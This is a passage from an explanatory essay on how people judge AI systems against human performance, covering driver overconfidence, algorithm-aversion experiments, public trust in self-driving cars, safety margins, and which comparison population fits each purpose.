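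The second survey is better evidence of overconfidence, because the median driver can't be safer than 76% of drivers. The first answer could be partly right. In the earlier example of 90 safe drivers and ten dangerous ones, crashes would fall by half if everyone drove like the median driver. A typical driver can therefore have good reason to refuse a car that is only 10% safer than the mean.

Shariff and colleagues then tested whether correcting people's overconfidence would change how safe they required self-driving cars to be. They told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Those participants rated their own driving at about the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They were also willing to ride with a less safe human driver, but the standard they set for self-driving cars was not measurably different.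 Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people demand such safe self-driving cars.

### Losing trust after a mistake

People also react more strongly to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who takes a wrong turning while trying to avoid traffic. Most people would forgive themselves for the mistake, but many would stop trusting a satnav that made it.

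In the first of their five experiments, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. Some first saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 students, along with those students' real results. Everyone then chose to rely on either the model or their own judgement for ten more predictions, and earned a dollar for each one that was close enough. The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. Yet people who had seen it make predictions, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than a person.

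That choice cost them money, so calling it a bias is reasonable. Outside the laboratory, a sharp reaction to a machine's mistake can make more sense. Copies of a system can fail together, so a satnav that sends one driver down a closed road may send everyone else down it too. It may also do the same tomorrow, whereas a driver who takes a wrong turning will probably remember it. Neither difference mattered in the experiment, where people were betting only on average accuracy over ten predictions.

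Newer research suggests that the aversion is smaller than these studies imply and depends on the task. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined experiments with 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of an AI would be at about the 42nd percentile of ratings of people. The effect has been shrinking and was smaller in more realistic studies, but reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a separate review of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't call for personal attention. For example, they tend to welcome it for detecting fraud but not for therapy or job interviews.

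### Which demands are reasonable

Some demands that AI do better than people rest on a factual mistake. In a British survey described in Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 92% of 1,000 people underestimated how many people were killed or seriously injured on the roads in 2023. Their average guess was 11,402, and the true figure was 29,711. Someone who thinks the roads are that safe will underestimate how many deaths and injuries safer cars could prevent. In the same survey, 36.8% said they would use a driverless car that was as safe as a careful and competent driver, and about three in four would use one that was much safer.

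Even someone who knows the true figures can reasonably want a wide margin of safety, because small improvements are hard to prove. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a car that killed 10% fewer people would need to drive roughly 35 billion miles before its record was clearly better than theirs, while one that killed half as many would need only one or two billion. A person who rejects a car that its maker claims is 10% safer may doubt that the maker can know this. The margin could shrink as independent evidence builds up.

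This kind of doubt came up in workshops that the British government commissioned in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) found that participants distrusted information from manufacturers and had most confidence in independent checks and real-world safety data. They described good driving mainly in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and slowing down in bad conditions. Judging driving by behaviour is sensible when there are too few crashes to count. But participants also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided any accident they were shown, and no standard based on real people could require that.

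A demand for extra safety is therefore easiest to defend when it responds to uncertainty, shared faults or harm to people who didn't choose the risk. It is hardest to defend when people know the machine is better and the demand would keep a more dangerous driver, doctor or forecaster in the job.

### Matching the comparison to the purpose

The right comparison also changes when the AI helps people instead of replacing them: it is between what they can do with the AI and what they can do without it. Suppose 2% of novices could make a dangerous substance using only books and the internet, and 10% could with a model's help. The model has made success five times as likely, even if it scores far below an expert on a chemistry test. A model that scores above experts might add little if novices can't carry out its instructions. The average novice's performance can also be misleading, because one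 success is enough to cause a disaster.

| Purpose | Reference population | Statistic | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming general ability | A broad sample of adults | Percentile for each ability separately | Letting strong abilities hide weak ones in a single average |
| Replacing a worker | The people who would otherwise do this work, with their usual lapses and checks | Average harm per task, multiplied by the number of tasks | Using the average of a whole profession when the system replaces only some of its members |
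| Licensing a safety-critical system | Careful and competent people doing the same task in the same conditions | Rate of serious failures, with a margin of error, for each group at risk | Accepting a good overall average that includes impaired people or hides a danger to one group |
| Helping people who have no alternative | The same people without the system | Change in their outcomes, including harm from bad advice | Comparing the system with an expert they will never see, or assuming that they will never have a better option |
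| Judging how much a model could help a novice do harm | Novices with their usual tools but without the model | Difference in the share who succeed with and without the model | Treating the model's own test score as a measure of how much it helps |
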